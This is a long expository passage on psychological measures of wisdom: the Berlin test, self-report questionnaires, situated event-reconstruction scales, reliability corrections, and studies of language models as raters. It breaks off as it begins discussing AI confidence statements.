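These replies deal with the proverbs better than with the intelligent person. Glück remembers interviewing a man in his thirties who sounded very wise and seemed to know very well what the researchers wanted to hear. She doubted that he would act half as wisely if he faced the problem himself. Nobody checked her impression against the man's life, but under the Berlin criteria she could not lower his score for what she felt was missing.

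*Gender Effect on Views of Wisdom and Wisdom Levels*, a review of research on wisdom in men and women, argues that performance measures tend to equate wisdom with cognitive ability and neglect morality. None of the five Berlin criteria requires the advice to be kind or fair, so a well-informed manipulator could score highly. In the Austrian study, Berlin scores had no relation to empathy (*r* = −0.01), though the empathy scores were self-ratings and are open to the same doubts as self-ratings of wisdom.

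The Berlin test measures maximal rather than typical performance. Participants have time to think, a patient listener and nothing at stake, whereas people in a real crisis are often frightened or angry and badly want a particular outcome. Glück and Weststrate argue that people who reason wisely in the laboratory may not act wisely in difficult situations unless they also stay calm, empathetic and open-minded under stress.

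Igor Grossmann and Ethan Kross (2014) asked people to imagine that either their own partner or a friend's partner had been unfaithful. People reasoned more wisely about the friend's trouble than about their own. The gap disappeared when the researchers had them think about their own situation as an outsider would. The participants evidently could reason wisely about their own relationships, but didn't do so without prompting. A test that asks only about other people's problems would miss this failure.

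A high score on such a test therefore shows that a person can reason wisely, but not how often they do. A low score can come from someone who can't think well about a stranger's problem in a quiet room, and who is unlikely to do better in the middle of a divorce. But it can also come from someone who would handle the real situation well and isn't inclined to discuss it in general terms, like the people who concentrated on keeping the suicidal caller alive.

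Researchers have tried to make the problems more realistic. Thomas and Kunzmann (2013) showed participants videos of real couples discussing serious conflicts in their marriages, and scored the responses by the Berlin criteria. Glück reports that the videos drew out more wisdom-related knowledge than the written problems did, so responses to a two-sentence description may not show all that people can do. However, the participants were still responding to other people's conflicts rather than their own.

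### Eloquence and expense

Raters see only a transcript, so people who speak well may have an advantage. The Austrian evidence is fairly reassuring, because Berlin scores correlated at only 0.13 with vocabulary and 0.10 with inductive reasoning, neither statistically significant. But other studies have found a link with intelligence, and the better-educated Austrian participants scored higher, especially on procedural knowledge and value relativism. The vocabulary test was also multiple-choice, so it measured whether people recognised words, not whether they could explain a complicated thought aloud to a stranger.

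A multiple-choice wisdom test would remove the need for eloquence. Glück and her colleagues tried to write one and failed. Their attempts suggested that many more people can pick the wisest option from a list than can produce a wise answer. Requiring people to answer in their own words is therefore unfair to the less articulate, but it is also part of what makes the test hard.

The tests are also expensive. The two interview sessions in the Austrian study averaged about an hour and a half each, though they covered more than the Berlin problem. Participants received €70, and the ten raters received €300 each. Rating 94 answers to a single problem therefore cost €3,000, or about €32 an answer, not counting interviewing and transcription. To save money, the researchers did not transcribe the other 76 participants' interviews. They had tried written answers and smaller panels of raters in earlier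 studies, but neither worked well.

### Language models as raters

Language models could cut most of the cost of rating if they rate as well as people do. In the most direct test so far, *Shadows of wisdom* (Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann, 2024), several models classified 347 Canadian and American adults' accounts of workplace conflicts for intellectual humility, perspective-taking, open-mindedness and search for a compromise. The researchers compared the results with those of expert human coders.

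The best models agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time, with a median kappa of 0.80. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This is strong agreement for such a subtle task, but the models were somewhat weaker on intellectual humility.

D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, found that people also have difficulty identifying humility. Three annotators labelled about 350 Reddit posts on American politics, discussing their disagreements and revising the definitions between rounds. Even after the rarest labels were dropped, their average agreement was only 0.63 on kappa. The annotators then settled their remaining differences together, and the team used the agreed labels to test OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It scored 0.74 on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and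 falls when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms. The model labelled about 40% of the humble posts as neutral. It judged each post alone, whereas the annotators could see the surrounding conversation, which may be needed to tell whether "fair point" is sincere or sarcastic.

GPT-4.1 is well behind current models, which appear to be better raters. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took classification tasks from 14 political science studies. They coded the texts themselves, without discussing difficult cases, and gave the same texts and written instructions to 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The recent models agreed with the human coders about as often as the humans agreed with one another. The models disagreed among themselves mostly about the texts that divided the humans, and clearer instructions improved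 agreement all round.

If wisdom ratings follow the same pattern, a model whose rating of life-span contextualism differs from a human's isn't necessarily wrong, since the two human raters in Austria often disagreed about it too. The pattern may not hold, because the political tasks required a yes or no, while Berlin raters choose among seven levels and compare each answer with an ideal. Agreement with human raters also can't reveal a bias that models and humans share. If both give too much credit to polished prose, their ratings will agree and the same people will be overrated.

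Self-ratings would be an even worse standard to check the models against. *Assessing personality using zero shot generative AI scoring* (2026) had seven commercial models infer personality traits from people's streams of thought and video diaries. The models' scores matched people's self-ratings about as well as, or better than, ratings by others usually do. Agreement with self-ratings is a reasonable check for a trait like extraversion, but a model that matched people's ratings of their own wisdom would also reproduce their self-flattery.

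Researchers also need to check a model again when they use it on a new kind of text. *Chrysalis* (2025) used GPT-4o to look for intellectual humility in the messages of people who were learning with AI, and cited the workplace study's figure of more than 80% agreement. On average, the model found humility in 24% of a participant's messages when an AI tutored them, and in 10% when they learned by teaching an AI. At the 10% rate, 80% agreement would be no better than chance, because two raters who each labeled a random 10% of messages "humble" would agree 82% of the time, mostly on messages that were "not humble". The difference between 24% and 10% is hard to interpret in any case, since people have more reason to say "I don't understand" to a tutor than to a pupil.

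## Reports about specific recent events

In a situated measure, people answer questions about one recent event, so they don't have to average over many occasions as they would for a general questionnaire. The event also comes from their own lives and had an outcome that mattered to them, unlike the problems in the Berlin test.

The main situated measure of wisdom is the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale. Justin Brienza, Igor Grossmann and three colleagues at the University of Waterloo introduced it in *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance*, which included a total of 4,463 participants.

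### Rebuilding the event

The scale uses event reconstruction, which grew out of research on how people feel over the course of a day. Participants choose a difficult conflict or disagreement they had with a friend or someone at work in the past few months, which must be a single occasion rather than a recurring problem. They then answer questions about when and where it happened, how it unfolded, and what they were thinking and feeling. Recalling these details should help them remember the event itself and rely less on their general picture of themselves.

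Suppose a nurse quarrelled with a colleague over who would work on Christmas Day. She might recall that it was a Tuesday, that they were in the staff room, and that the colleague had just finished a night shift. Only then does she read 21 statements about what she did "while this situation was unfolding", and rate each from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). The statements cover five aspects of wise reasoning:

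| Aspect | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's perspectives | 4 | "Put myself in the other person's shoes" |
| Change and different possible outcomes | 4 | "Looked for different solutions as the situation evolved" |
| Intellectual humility | 4 | "Double-checked whether my opinion on the situation might be incorrect" |
| Compromise and resolution | 5 | "Tried my best to find a way to accommodate both of us" |
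| An outsider's viewpoint | 4 | "Wondered what I would think if I was somebody else watching the situation" |

The researchers began with 46 statements, nine of them reversed. Participants answered the reversed statements alike because they were worded negatively, regardless of their content, so the researchers dropped them. Every remaining statement describes something wise, so a person who tends to say yes to everything will score high.

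### Whether it reduces self-flattery

One sample of about 700 American adults completed the new scale and several measures of bias. About 240 of them also completed each of the three general wisdom questionnaires. Besides self-deception and impression management, the researchers measured the bias blind spot, which is the belief that one is less prone to bias than other people. Participants read a description of self-serving bias, then rated how susceptible they and the average American were to it. These were the correlations:

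| Wisdom measure | Self-deception | Impression management | Bias blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situated Wise Reasoning Scale | −0.05 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Impression management shares 16% of its variance with Ardelt's questionnaire and about 0.5% with the situated scale. The journal later published a correction to the article's online supplement only, in which the researchers added a clarifying note and further factor analyses.

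The difference might have come from the items' content rather than the focus on one event. The general questionnaires ask about humour, painful experiences and peace of mind, and the situated scale doesn't. To test this, Brienza and colleagues reworded some of their own items as general tendencies, for example "I keep an eye out for ways things might change over time". They gave 14 such items to 501 students and dropped one that didn't fit with the others. Scores on the reworded items correlated at 0.30 with impression management and 0.17 with self-deception, much as scores on the older questionnaires did.

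This is the most telling result in the study, because it suggests that people flatter themselves more when they describe themselves in general, even when the items cover much the same content. But the groups differed in more than the wording of the items. Canadian students answered the reworded items, while American adults recruited online answered the situated scale. The students also rated their agreement on a six-point scale, while the adults used a five-point scale to rate how much they had done something. The students' impression management score came from only three items, though such a short, unreliable measure would normally weaken a correlation. A better test would have randomly assigned people to one of the two versions. It would also have included a third group who thought of a specific event but skipped the questions about where and when it happened, since this study can't show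 whether those questions help.

Another problem is that these measures of bias are themselves questionnaires about what a person is like in general, with items such as "I never cover up my mistakes". Someone with an inflated opinion of her own character will agree with that item and with general statements about her wisdom. She can also give a flattering account of one quarrel, but a questionnaire about her general character may not detect that. So part of the drop in the correlations may have come from the change of format.

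Participants' ratings of blame suggest that such stories are common. Another sample of about 600 adults rated how far they and the other person were responsible for the conflict, were to blame, and could have been wiser. On a five-point scale, they gave the other person an average of 3.8 and themselves 2.4. In a representative sample of quarrels, the two sides should average about the same. People must have picked quarrels in which the other person was at fault, or remembered them in their own favour, or both. However, people with higher situated scores accepted more of the responsibility, which is evidence in favour of the wisdom scale.

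### Comparison with observers and with choices

Brienza and colleagues also compared self-reports with the judgment of trained raters. In March 2014, just after the referendum in Crimea, they had 240 people read a summary of the conflict in Ukraine and write about how it might unfold, why, and what should be done. The participants then completed a version of the 21 items about their thinking while writing. Two raters who didn't know the hypotheses scored the written answers for wise reasoning.

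People who reported wiser reasoning got higher ratings, but the link was weak. A self-report one unit higher went with a rating 0.19 units higher (the unstandardised coefficient). The test statistic implies a correlation of about 0.19 as well, or 3% to 4% of shared variance. For intellectual humility, the coefficient was 0.11 and not statistically significant. The researchers point out that self-ratings and observers' ratings agree about this well for other traits. However, the conditions were favourable because participants were reporting on thoughts they had written down minutes earlier, about a conflict in which few of them had a personal stake. The raters did not assess how participants behaved in their own conflicts.

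People's reports of how they thought about Ukraine correlated at 0.44 with their reports of how they thought about a conflict with a friend. This correlation was stronger than the one between their reports and raters' assessments of what they wrote. People may reason in similar ways about wars and friendships, or they may just answer this kind of item in similar ways.

Another comparison used choices in two games. In one, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, players could overfish shared waters or take a sustainable catch. People with higher situated scores were slightly more likely to choose the sustainable catch (a correlation of 0.17). In the other game, the correlation between scores and leaving chips in a common pot was weaker (0.12) and not statistically significant. No money depended on either choice, so the choices were closer to statements of intention than to real cooperation.

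### How much one person varies

If people are much wiser in some situations than in others, one event is a poor guide to how wise they generally are.

When 290 participants completed the situated scale again at least two years later, their two scores correlated at 0.48. They were free to describe any conflict each time, and may have chosen similar ones. A sample of 300 adults, about half of them from Britain and Ireland, had to describe two conflicts with different kinds of people, such as a friend and a family member. Their scores correlated at only 0.29, even though they gave the two reports minutes apart. Careless answering is an unlikely explanation, since answers about each conflict were highly consistent (the alphas were above 0.90). Glück found a similar correlation, about 0.30, when raters scored two accounts by the same person, so the variation isn't limited to self-reports.

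How wisely people reported reasoning depended partly on the conflict. They reported wiser reasoning about conflicts with friends than about conflicts at work, and about conflicts they considered serious. North American men reported wiser reasoning about conflicts with women than about conflicts with other men. Questionnaires about general tendencies can't reveal these differences.

Grossmann, Gerlach and Denissen, in *Wise reasoning in the face of everyday life challenges*, used a diary instead of a single session. People recorded their reflections on each day's difficulties. The same person's reasoning varied substantially, and it was wiser when other people were involved. The researchers estimated that it would take at least nine occasions to gauge someone's general level, according to The Psychologist.

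The Spearman–Brown formula gives a similar result for the situated scale. If scores for two different kinds of conflict correlate at 0.29, the average of three has a reliability of 0.55, and the average of nine 0.79. Brienza and colleagues recommend three conflicts of at least two kinds as a compromise between accuracy and effort. Three conflicts may be enough to compare large groups but are too few to assess an individual reliably.

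A handbook chapter, *Wisdom As State versus Trait* (2019), argues that we should think of a trait as a distribution of states, meaning all the ways a person behaves on different occasions and how often they behave in each way. On this view, if a woman is fair-minded at work but unreasonable with her sister, both behaviors are part of how wise she is, and neither hides her true level of wisdom. A test that samples only her working life will miss how she behaves with her sister.

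### Six questions in the United States and Honduras

*Measuring intellectual humility through situated behavior* (Rudnev, Rodriguez de la Rosa and colleagues, 2026) used event reconstruction to study intellectual humility, one part of wise reasoning, in three kinds of disagreement. Each participant recalled one disagreement of their own choosing, one in which they had been wrong, and one in which they had been right.

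The researchers wanted questions that would also work for people with little schooling, so they began with 30 interviews in rural Honduras. Villagers found it easier to talk about events in their own lives than about imaginary ones, but had trouble with numerical scales and disliked questions that seemed repetitive. The final version has only six items, such as whether the person "listened carefully to what the other person was saying". Respondents first answer yes or no, and those who answer yes then say whether they did so somewhat or very much.

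Two of the six items are reversed: thinking that one's own opinion was worth more, and trying to convince the other person. Someone who says yes to these and also to listening carefully may simply tend to say yes. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate this tendency separately and remove it from the humility scores.

Two of the three samples were Hispanic and Latino adults in the United States, who answered online in English or Spanish. The third was 2,567 adults in 136 Honduran villages, whom interviewers questioned in person. About 5% of the villagers had a secondary education.

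The researchers excluded 280 of the 637 English-speaking participants and 298 of the 534 Spanish-speaking ones from the online samples, nearly half the total, because their written answers seemed to come from bots or from people who weren't paying attention. Some had written "Good study" where they should have named the person they disagreed with. Removing such answers was reasonable, but a technical error had prevented the researchers from recording participants' age, sex and ethnicity individually, so nobody can tell how the remaining participants differed from the excluded ones in these respects.

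In these two samples, after allowing for measurement error, 74% and 81% of the variance in intellectual humility was between the same person's three disagreements rather than between people. Rudnev and colleagues say in their discussion that this range holds for every sample, but their results for Honduras imply 56%. They suggest that people answer more consistently face to face, or that village life offers less variety. All three figures might have been lower if the instructions had asked for people's last three disagreements instead of contrasting events.

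Participants in all three samples reported the most humility when they had been wrong and the least when they had been right. In Honduras, this difference appeared only after the researchers removed the effect of participants' tendency to say yes.

This is a problem for the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, which has no reversed items. The English-speaking participants also completed this scale, answering about the disagreement they had chosen freely. Their tendency to say yes, estimated from the six-item test, correlated at between 0.23 and 0.32 with each of the scale's five parts. The part about the limits of one's knowledge correlated almost as strongly with this tendency (0.31) as with intellectual humility itself (0.32). The tendency to say yes also correlated slightly with social desirability (0.18), whereas the adjusted humility scores did not (−0.01). The lack of reversed items may therefore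 let back in a little of the bias that the situated format was supposed to keep out.

Across their three disagreements, people's adjusted scores correlated at 0.28 with a standard questionnaire on intellectual humility, which has items such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong". The two measures therefore share about 8% of their variance. This result is hard to interpret, because if general questionnaires are as flawed as the researchers argue, both good and bad measures would correlate weakly with them. The correlations with agreeableness (0.35) and with confidence in one's own abilities (0.34) were slightly higher, so the six items may partly measure being pleasant and self-assured.

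### Memory and the choice of event

When people report on a specific event, their score depends on which event they recall. Honduran men reported slightly more humility than women, which Rudnev and colleagues hadn't expected. But the women were more likely to recall a disagreement with someone of lower status, often one of their children, while the men were more likely to recall one with a friend, colleague or boss. Both men and women reported more humility toward people of higher status. Once the researchers took the other person's status into account, the difference between men and women was no longer statistically significant.

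Asking participants for one error and one success limits this freedom of choice, but it excludes unsettled disagreements, because participants don't yet know whether they were right. Many disagreements are never settled, and intellectual humility is arguably most useful while the answer is still unknown.

Memory is the other weak point. Brienza and colleagues cite evidence that reconstructing an event afterwards can come close to what people report during the day itself. But much of that research is about feelings and activities, and it is probably easier to remember having been angry than having double-checked an opinion. Later knowledge can also distort the memory. If the nurse has since learned that the manager had promised her colleague Christmas Day off, she may sincerely recall having wondered at the time whether there was something she didn't know.

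The same thing could explain part of the difference between reports of being wrong and reports of being right, which Rudnev and colleagues treat as strong evidence that their test measures humility. People can only report an error they have already admitted to themselves, and knowing that the other person was right gives them a reason to remember having listened.

With event reconstruction, people answer an easier question, researchers can see how people differ from one situation to the next, and the scores have little or no connection to the usual measures of social desirability. None of this shows that the reports are accurate. Rudnev and colleagues say that their approach helps to overcome the humility paradox, but a man who constantly interrupts without noticing will still report, without trying to impress anyone, that he listened carefully.

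Checking his answer would require a recording of the conversation. Developers often have one for an AI model, but hardly anyone has one for a family argument. Without a recording, researchers could put the same six questions to the person he was arguing with. Both teams suggest collecting ratings from other people in future work, but neither did so for the conflicts their participants recalled.

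## How weakly the measures agree, and why

The most useful evidence on whether wisdom tests agree comes from the Austrian study, in which 170 people filled in three questionnaires and raters scored 94 of their answers to the Berlin test. Glück and colleagues found these correlations:

| | Webster's Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale | Ardelt's Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale | Levenson's Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory |
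|---|---|---|---|
| Ardelt's scale | 0.26 | | |
| Levenson's inventory | 0.50 | 0.58 | |
| Berlin test | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Self-report doesn't fully explain the weak agreement, because some of the questionnaires also agree weakly with each other. Levenson's inventory agrees fairly well with Webster's and Ardelt's questionnaires, but those two correlate at only 0.26, about the same as Ardelt's and the Berlin test. Measures that rely on raters agree no better. Berlin scores correlated at 0.22 with ratings of the same people's interviews about a serious conflict, and at 0.20 with ratings of their interviews about a very difficult event.

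With only 94 people, an observed correlation of 0.25 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.43, so the difference between 0.23 and 0.30 means little. Other studies give similar figures, however. Dong and colleagues put the usual range at 0.20 to 0.40. (Their meta-analysis pooled wisdom's correlations with other things, such as age and well-being. It did not pool the correlations between wisdom tests, so this range is a summary of the literature and not a calculated average.)

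Glück and colleagues also ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together. They entered 14 scores: the five parts of Webster's scale, the three dimensions of Ardelt's, the five Berlin criteria and the total for Levenson's inventory. Three factors accounted for 64.6% of the variance, and they largely matched Webster's scale, Ardelt's scale and the Berlin test. Levenson's total was related to all three factors.

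The Webster and Ardelt factors correlated at 0.11, the Webster and Berlin factors at 0.13, and the Ardelt and Berlin factors at 0.17. These correlations should be strong if the tests measure a single quality.

The analysis probably makes the tests look more separate than they are. Raters scored all five Berlin criteria from a single answer, which would tend to group the criteria together whatever they measured. Levenson's inventory and Webster's openness items also counted towards more than one factor, which accounted for some of the overlap that would otherwise have appeared as correlations between factors. Even so, focusing on what the questionnaires share doesn't bring them closer to the Berlin test. Glück and colleagues built a 20-item scale from the most typical questionnaire items, and it correlated with the Berlin test at 0.21.

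### Different definitions

The tests may disagree because their designers meant different things by wisdom. In that case, a weak correlation doesn't necessarily mean either test is faulty.

Webster's scale has a part called "reminiscence and reflectiveness", and Ardelt's has a "reflective dimension". In the Austrian data, people who scored higher on one scored slightly lower on the other (*r* = −0.16). This is possible because the questions differ. Webster asks how often people think about their past and whether they use it to deal with the present. Ardelt asks mostly about looking at a problem from several sides and questioning one's own part in it. Someone who broods over old grievances could think about the past often but rarely consider other sides or question their own part in it. *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?* (Dang, King and Inzlicht, 2020) describes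 the jingle fallacy, which is the assumption that two measures with the same name must measure the same thing.

Tests with different formats can also agree when their content is similar. Ardelt's cognitive dimension, which is about wanting to think deeply, correlated with most of the Berlin criteria, even though people rate themselves on Ardelt's scale and raters score the Berlin test.

Glück and colleagues tried to explain the pattern by sorting the tests' content into three kinds of wisdom: insight into one's own life, insight into life in general, and concern for others. This sorting matched the three factors fairly well, but it did not match the tests' correlations with other qualities. Webster's scale is mostly about oneself, yet it correlated most strongly with skill in handling other people's emotions (0.45). Ardelt's scale has the most content about other people, but its highest correlation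 was with skill in handling one's own emotions (0.63). Participants rated these skills themselves, so a generally favourable self-image may have blurred the differences.

Measures of wisdom can agree weakly even when they share a definition, so different definitions can't be the whole explanation. In the study of how people reasoned about Ukraine, participants and raters both judged the same written answers for wise reasoning, and their judgments correlated at only about 0.19.

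The parts of a single definition of wisdom can also vary separately. In *Wisdom Reconsidered*, Smith, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) followed 499 North American adults for a year. Participants repeatedly recalled bad experiences and rated how far they had shown intellectual humility, recognised uncertainty and change, considered other perspectives and looked for a compromise. A network model, which treated these four features as distinct but connected, fitted the ratings better than a model that treated them as signs of one underlying trait. Network models are flexible and can fit well for other reasons, so the result doesn't prove that the features have no common source. But if they are distinct, two accurate tests that weight them differently will rank people differently.

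### Questionnaires as a shared method

A generally favourable self-image should make people's scores on different questionnaires more alike. In the Austrian study, the questionnaires correlated at 0.45 with one another on average and at 0.26 with the Berlin test, so their shared reliance on self-report may have raised the agreement among them.

The effect of self-report as a method can't be very strong, or Webster's and Ardelt's scales would agree better. Glück and colleagues concluded that it explained little of the variance, since several parts of the questionnaires did not correlate with one another at all.

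However, two questionnaires don't necessarily use the same method. Most of Ardelt's items are reverse-scored, unlike Webster's, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read will score high on Webster's scale and low on Ardelt's. This tendency would lower the correlation between the scales, while flattering self-descriptions would raise it. The study measured neither effect, so both could be large and partly cancel out.

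### Unreliable scores

Random error in either test makes a correlation look weaker than it is. Charles Spearman, an early psychologist of intelligence, devised a correction:

estimated true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

For Ardelt's scale and the Berlin test, the observed correlation is 0.25 and the reliabilities are 0.86 and 0.85:

0.25 / √(0.86 × 0.85) = 0.25 / 0.855 ≈ 0.29

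The correction raises the shared variance from about 6% to 9%. For Webster's and Ardelt's questionnaires, the same calculation raises the correlation from 0.26 to only 0.30. Inconsistent items and disagreements between raters therefore explain very little of the gap.

But the Berlin figure of 0.85 comes from a single problem, so it leaves out how much people's scores would change on another. Suppose that people's scores on two Berlin problems correlated at 0.50. That would be the reliability of a single problem, and the corrected figure would be

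0.25 / √(0.86 × 0.50) = 0.25 / 0.656 ≈ 0.38

If the correlation between problems were only 0.30, as Glück found for two accounts of difficult events by the same person, the corrected figure would be 0.49. That is nearly double 0.25, but the measures would still share only 24% of their variance.

The formula can also be solved for reliability. If the two tests measured exactly the same thing and only measurement error lowered their correlation, the reliability of a single Berlin problem would be only about 0.07. People's answers to one problem would then barely predict their answers to the next. Reliability that low is very unlikely, because Dong and colleagues report that Berlin scores are reasonably consistent across problems.

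Corrected correlations are less precise than they look, because the correction magnifies sampling error along with the correlation. If we assume a reliability of 0.50, the range of 0.05 to 0.43 becomes 0.08 to 0.66.

The sample may also have weakened the correlations. Only about 10% of the people invited to join the control group agreed, and Glück and colleagues suspect that those who did were more interested than most in life's difficult questions. If the sample included few very wise or very unwise people, every test would have been worse at telling participants apart.

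### Best and usual performance

The Berlin test measures people's maximal performance, while questionnaires are about their typical performance. Someone who can reason wisely but seldom does could therefore score high on the test and low on a questionnaire, and both scores could be accurate.

Dang and colleagues give the example of a study of empathy in people with "dark" personality traits, meaning narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others. These traits were strongly correlated with self-reported empathy but unrelated to performance on highly reliable empathy tests. Such people seem able to work out what others feel, but not inclined to empathise with them. If so, a researcher who treated the test and the questionnaire as interchangeable would misunderstand these people.

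The distinction between ability and habit may explain some of the gap between the Berlin test and the questionnaires. It can't explain why Webster's and Ardelt's scales disagree, since both ask about usual behaviour. Defenders of any test can also too easily use it to explain away every low correlation. To check whether this explanation holds for wisdom, researchers would need to observe the same people in the laboratory and in their own quarrels.

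### The same gap in other qualities

Wisdom questionnaires agree with the Berlin test better than one might expect from research on other qualities. Dang and colleagues collected meta-analyses and large studies of self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity, and found average correlations of 0 to 0.20 between self-reports and behavioural measures.

One of these meta-analyses, *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?* (Murphy and Lilienfeld, 2019), is especially relevant to wisdom because it examined the ability to recognise what other people think and feel, which people need to take another person's perspective. People's ratings of their own ability had a negligible relation to their performance on tasks.

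Self-reports can be inaccurate even when the thing they measure is clearly defined. Everyone knows what sitting is, and people have no special "best performance" at it. *Systematic comparative validation of self-report measures of sedentary time* compared posture sensor readings with 21 ways of asking people how long they sit. The correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.36, and 13 of the 21 were between 0.2 and 0.3. The recall period made little difference, and questions about the previous day were, if anything, slightly worse. Asking about a recent event may therefore not be enough to make reports accurate in a situated measure of wisdom.

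Students can also score well on a metacognition questionnaire even if they monitor their learning inaccurately. A student who checks often but badly can truthfully agree with the statement "I check whether I have understood what I read". So could the students whom Nelson and Narens describe, who studied each item until they felt sure of it and then recalled only 49%. Students may also mean different things by "check". One may reread the page, while another just notices that nothing seemed confusing.

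A weak correlation between such a questionnaire and a test of metacognition could therefore have at least two explanations. Students might be wrong about how often they check, or they might report that accurately but check poorly. A researcher could distinguish between these by recording how often students pause or reread and comparing their confidence with their results.

### Behavioural tests can fail too

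When a self-report and a behavioural test disagree, we shouldn't automatically believe the test. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) give a good reason for this in *The reliability paradox*. They gave students seven well-known tasks, three or four to each group, and repeated them about three weeks later. One was the Stroop task, in which people identify the colour of a word's letters. This takes longer when the word names a different colour, such as "red" in green letters. The size of the delay is supposed to show how well someone can suppress a distraction.

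The reliabilities of the seven tasks' main scores ranged from 0 to 0.82. The Stroop delay had a reliability of 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in another. The same students also completed an impulsiveness questionnaire, whose five parts had reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.91.

Tasks like the Stroop are popular because nearly everyone shows the effect, and to a similar degree. That makes them excellent for demonstrating that a distraction slows people down. But in simple terms, the reliability of a score for comparing people is

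differences between people / (differences between people + measurement error)

If people's scores hardly differ, even a small error can scramble their ranking. Hedge and colleagues found this with the flanker task, in which people report the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows around it. In the first group, the score for distraction had a typical error of 15 milliseconds and a reliability of 0.40. The plain response time on trials without conflicting arrows had a larger error, 24 milliseconds, but a higher reliability, 0.74, because people differ much more in general speed.

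Unreliable measurement can hide a strong relationship. Two of the tasks measured how well people hold back a response, and their scores correlated at 0.52, or an estimated 0.90 after correction for unreliability. But Stroop and flanker scores, which are both supposed to reflect resistance to distraction, correlated at only 0.14, and the correction raised this to 0.25. Rouder and Haaf (2019), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in experimental tasks*, reanalysed the data with a model that allowed for variation from trial to trial, and found evidence that Stroop and flanker scores do not correlate at all.

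Better analysis may make some tasks more reliable. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* found poor reliability with traditional statistics, but good to excellent reliability in almost every task when a newer model separated differences between people from noise. More trials also help. Even reliable tasks may still disagree with questionnaires. *Do Rating and Task Measures of Control Abilities Assess the Same Thing?*, a review of self-control research, concludes that poor reliability is not the only cause of the disagreement and that the two kinds of measure assess different aspects of control.

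The important practical test of a measure is whether it predicts something that matters. In the American charter schools described earlier, a task that let students choose between subtraction problems and Tetris gave a better comparison of schools than students' self-ratings did. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* found the opposite in low-income French schools, where a behavioural task predicted outcomes worse than questionnaires did. The strongest predictor was a questionnaire that teachers filled in about their students, which researchers had expected to be the worst method. So a task deserves no more trust than a questionnaire until someone has checked how well it predicts an outcome.

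Low agreement with self-reports can make a poor task seem to measure something deeper. The Implicit Association Test is meant to detect racial bias from how fast people sort faces and words, and many psychologists took its weak correlation with self-reported attitudes as a sign that it had found an unconscious bias. According to a later analysis cited by Dang and colleagues, the correlation is weak mainly because the test fails to capture differences between people. Olivier Corneille and Bertram Gawronski go further and argue that self-reports are better than such indirect measures, as Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Self-report measures outperform implicit tools in assessing thoughts and feelings*.

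### How the choice of measure changes the answer

Wisdom measures agree so weakly that a study's conclusions can depend on which one the researchers chose. In the Austrian study, the same participants completed both Webster's and Ardelt's questionnaires. Scores on Webster's rose slightly with age (*r* = 0.15, just short of statistical significance) and were associated with slightly poorer inductive reasoning (−0.15). Scores on Ardelt's fell with age (−0.17) and were associated with better reasoning (0.22).

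The disagreement matters more when researchers ask whether wise people are happier. In the later Austrian study by Glück, Weststrate and Scherpf, psychological well-being shared 37% of its variance with Levenson's inventory (*r* = 0.61) but less than 1% with the Berlin test (*r* = 0.09). A researcher using only the inventory could have concluded that wisdom is a major part of a good life, while one using only the Berlin test would have reported no connection.

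Even parts of the same questionnaire correlated differently with satisfaction with life. The correlation was 0.44 for the reflective dimension of Ardelt's scale and −0.04 for the cognitive dimension.

The null results for the Berlin test don't rule out a small relationship with well-being, because a sample of 155 could easily miss a correlation of 0.15. When Dong and colleagues pooled many studies, both self-reported wisdom and rated wisdom were related to well-being. But in their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they link self-reported wisdom to many benefits, including pleasant emotions, good relationships and self-acceptance, and link the ability to give wise answers only to personal growth and a sense of purpose.

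Research on wise people's values has the same problem. *Wisdom and value orientations* compared six wisdom measures in a sample that included 47 people nominated as wise. One questionnaire was significantly related to six values and another to five. Of the three tests that raters scored, one was related to a single value and the other two to none. Some of the relationships lost significance only after a correction for the many comparisons, so the contrast is probably smaller than these counts suggest. Still, a reader who saw the results for only one measure could not have known how much they depended on the choice of measure.

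### Sources of error

The studies of people described so far point to nine sources of error:

1. People flatter themselves: scores on the general wisdom questionnaires rise with self-deception and impression management.
2. People misjudge themselves: in one comparison, self-rated wisdom was unrelated to peers' ratings.
3. People judge by different standards, as the self-ratings in the charter schools suggest.
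4. Some people agree with almost anything, and they tend to score higher on the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale.
5. One occasion is a poor sample: the same person's reports about two different conflicts agree only weakly.
6. Raters disagree, as they did in Austria about life-span contextualism.
7. People can reason better than they usually do, as the study of unfaithful partners found.
8. Tests with similar names can measure different things, as Webster's and Ardelt's scores for reflection do.
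9. A task can work well in experiments but distinguish poorly between people, as the flanker task did.

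## AI confidence statements checked against right and wrong answers

An AI model's stated confidence in an answer is a self-report that researchers can check. They can collect 200 answers given with 80% confidence and count how many were right. If about 160 were, the confidence statements were accurate. Researchers can't check a self-report of wisdom such as "I always try to look at all sides of a problem" this way, because they have no record of how many sides the person looked at.

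Confidence statements also avoid two problems with wisdom questionnaires. Unlike "often", "80%" means the same thing to every respondent. And a model can answer thousands of questions, so nobody has to judge it on one occasion. However, the method needs questions with known answers, which rules out problems like Willa's family quarrel.

### How researchers obtain a confidence figure

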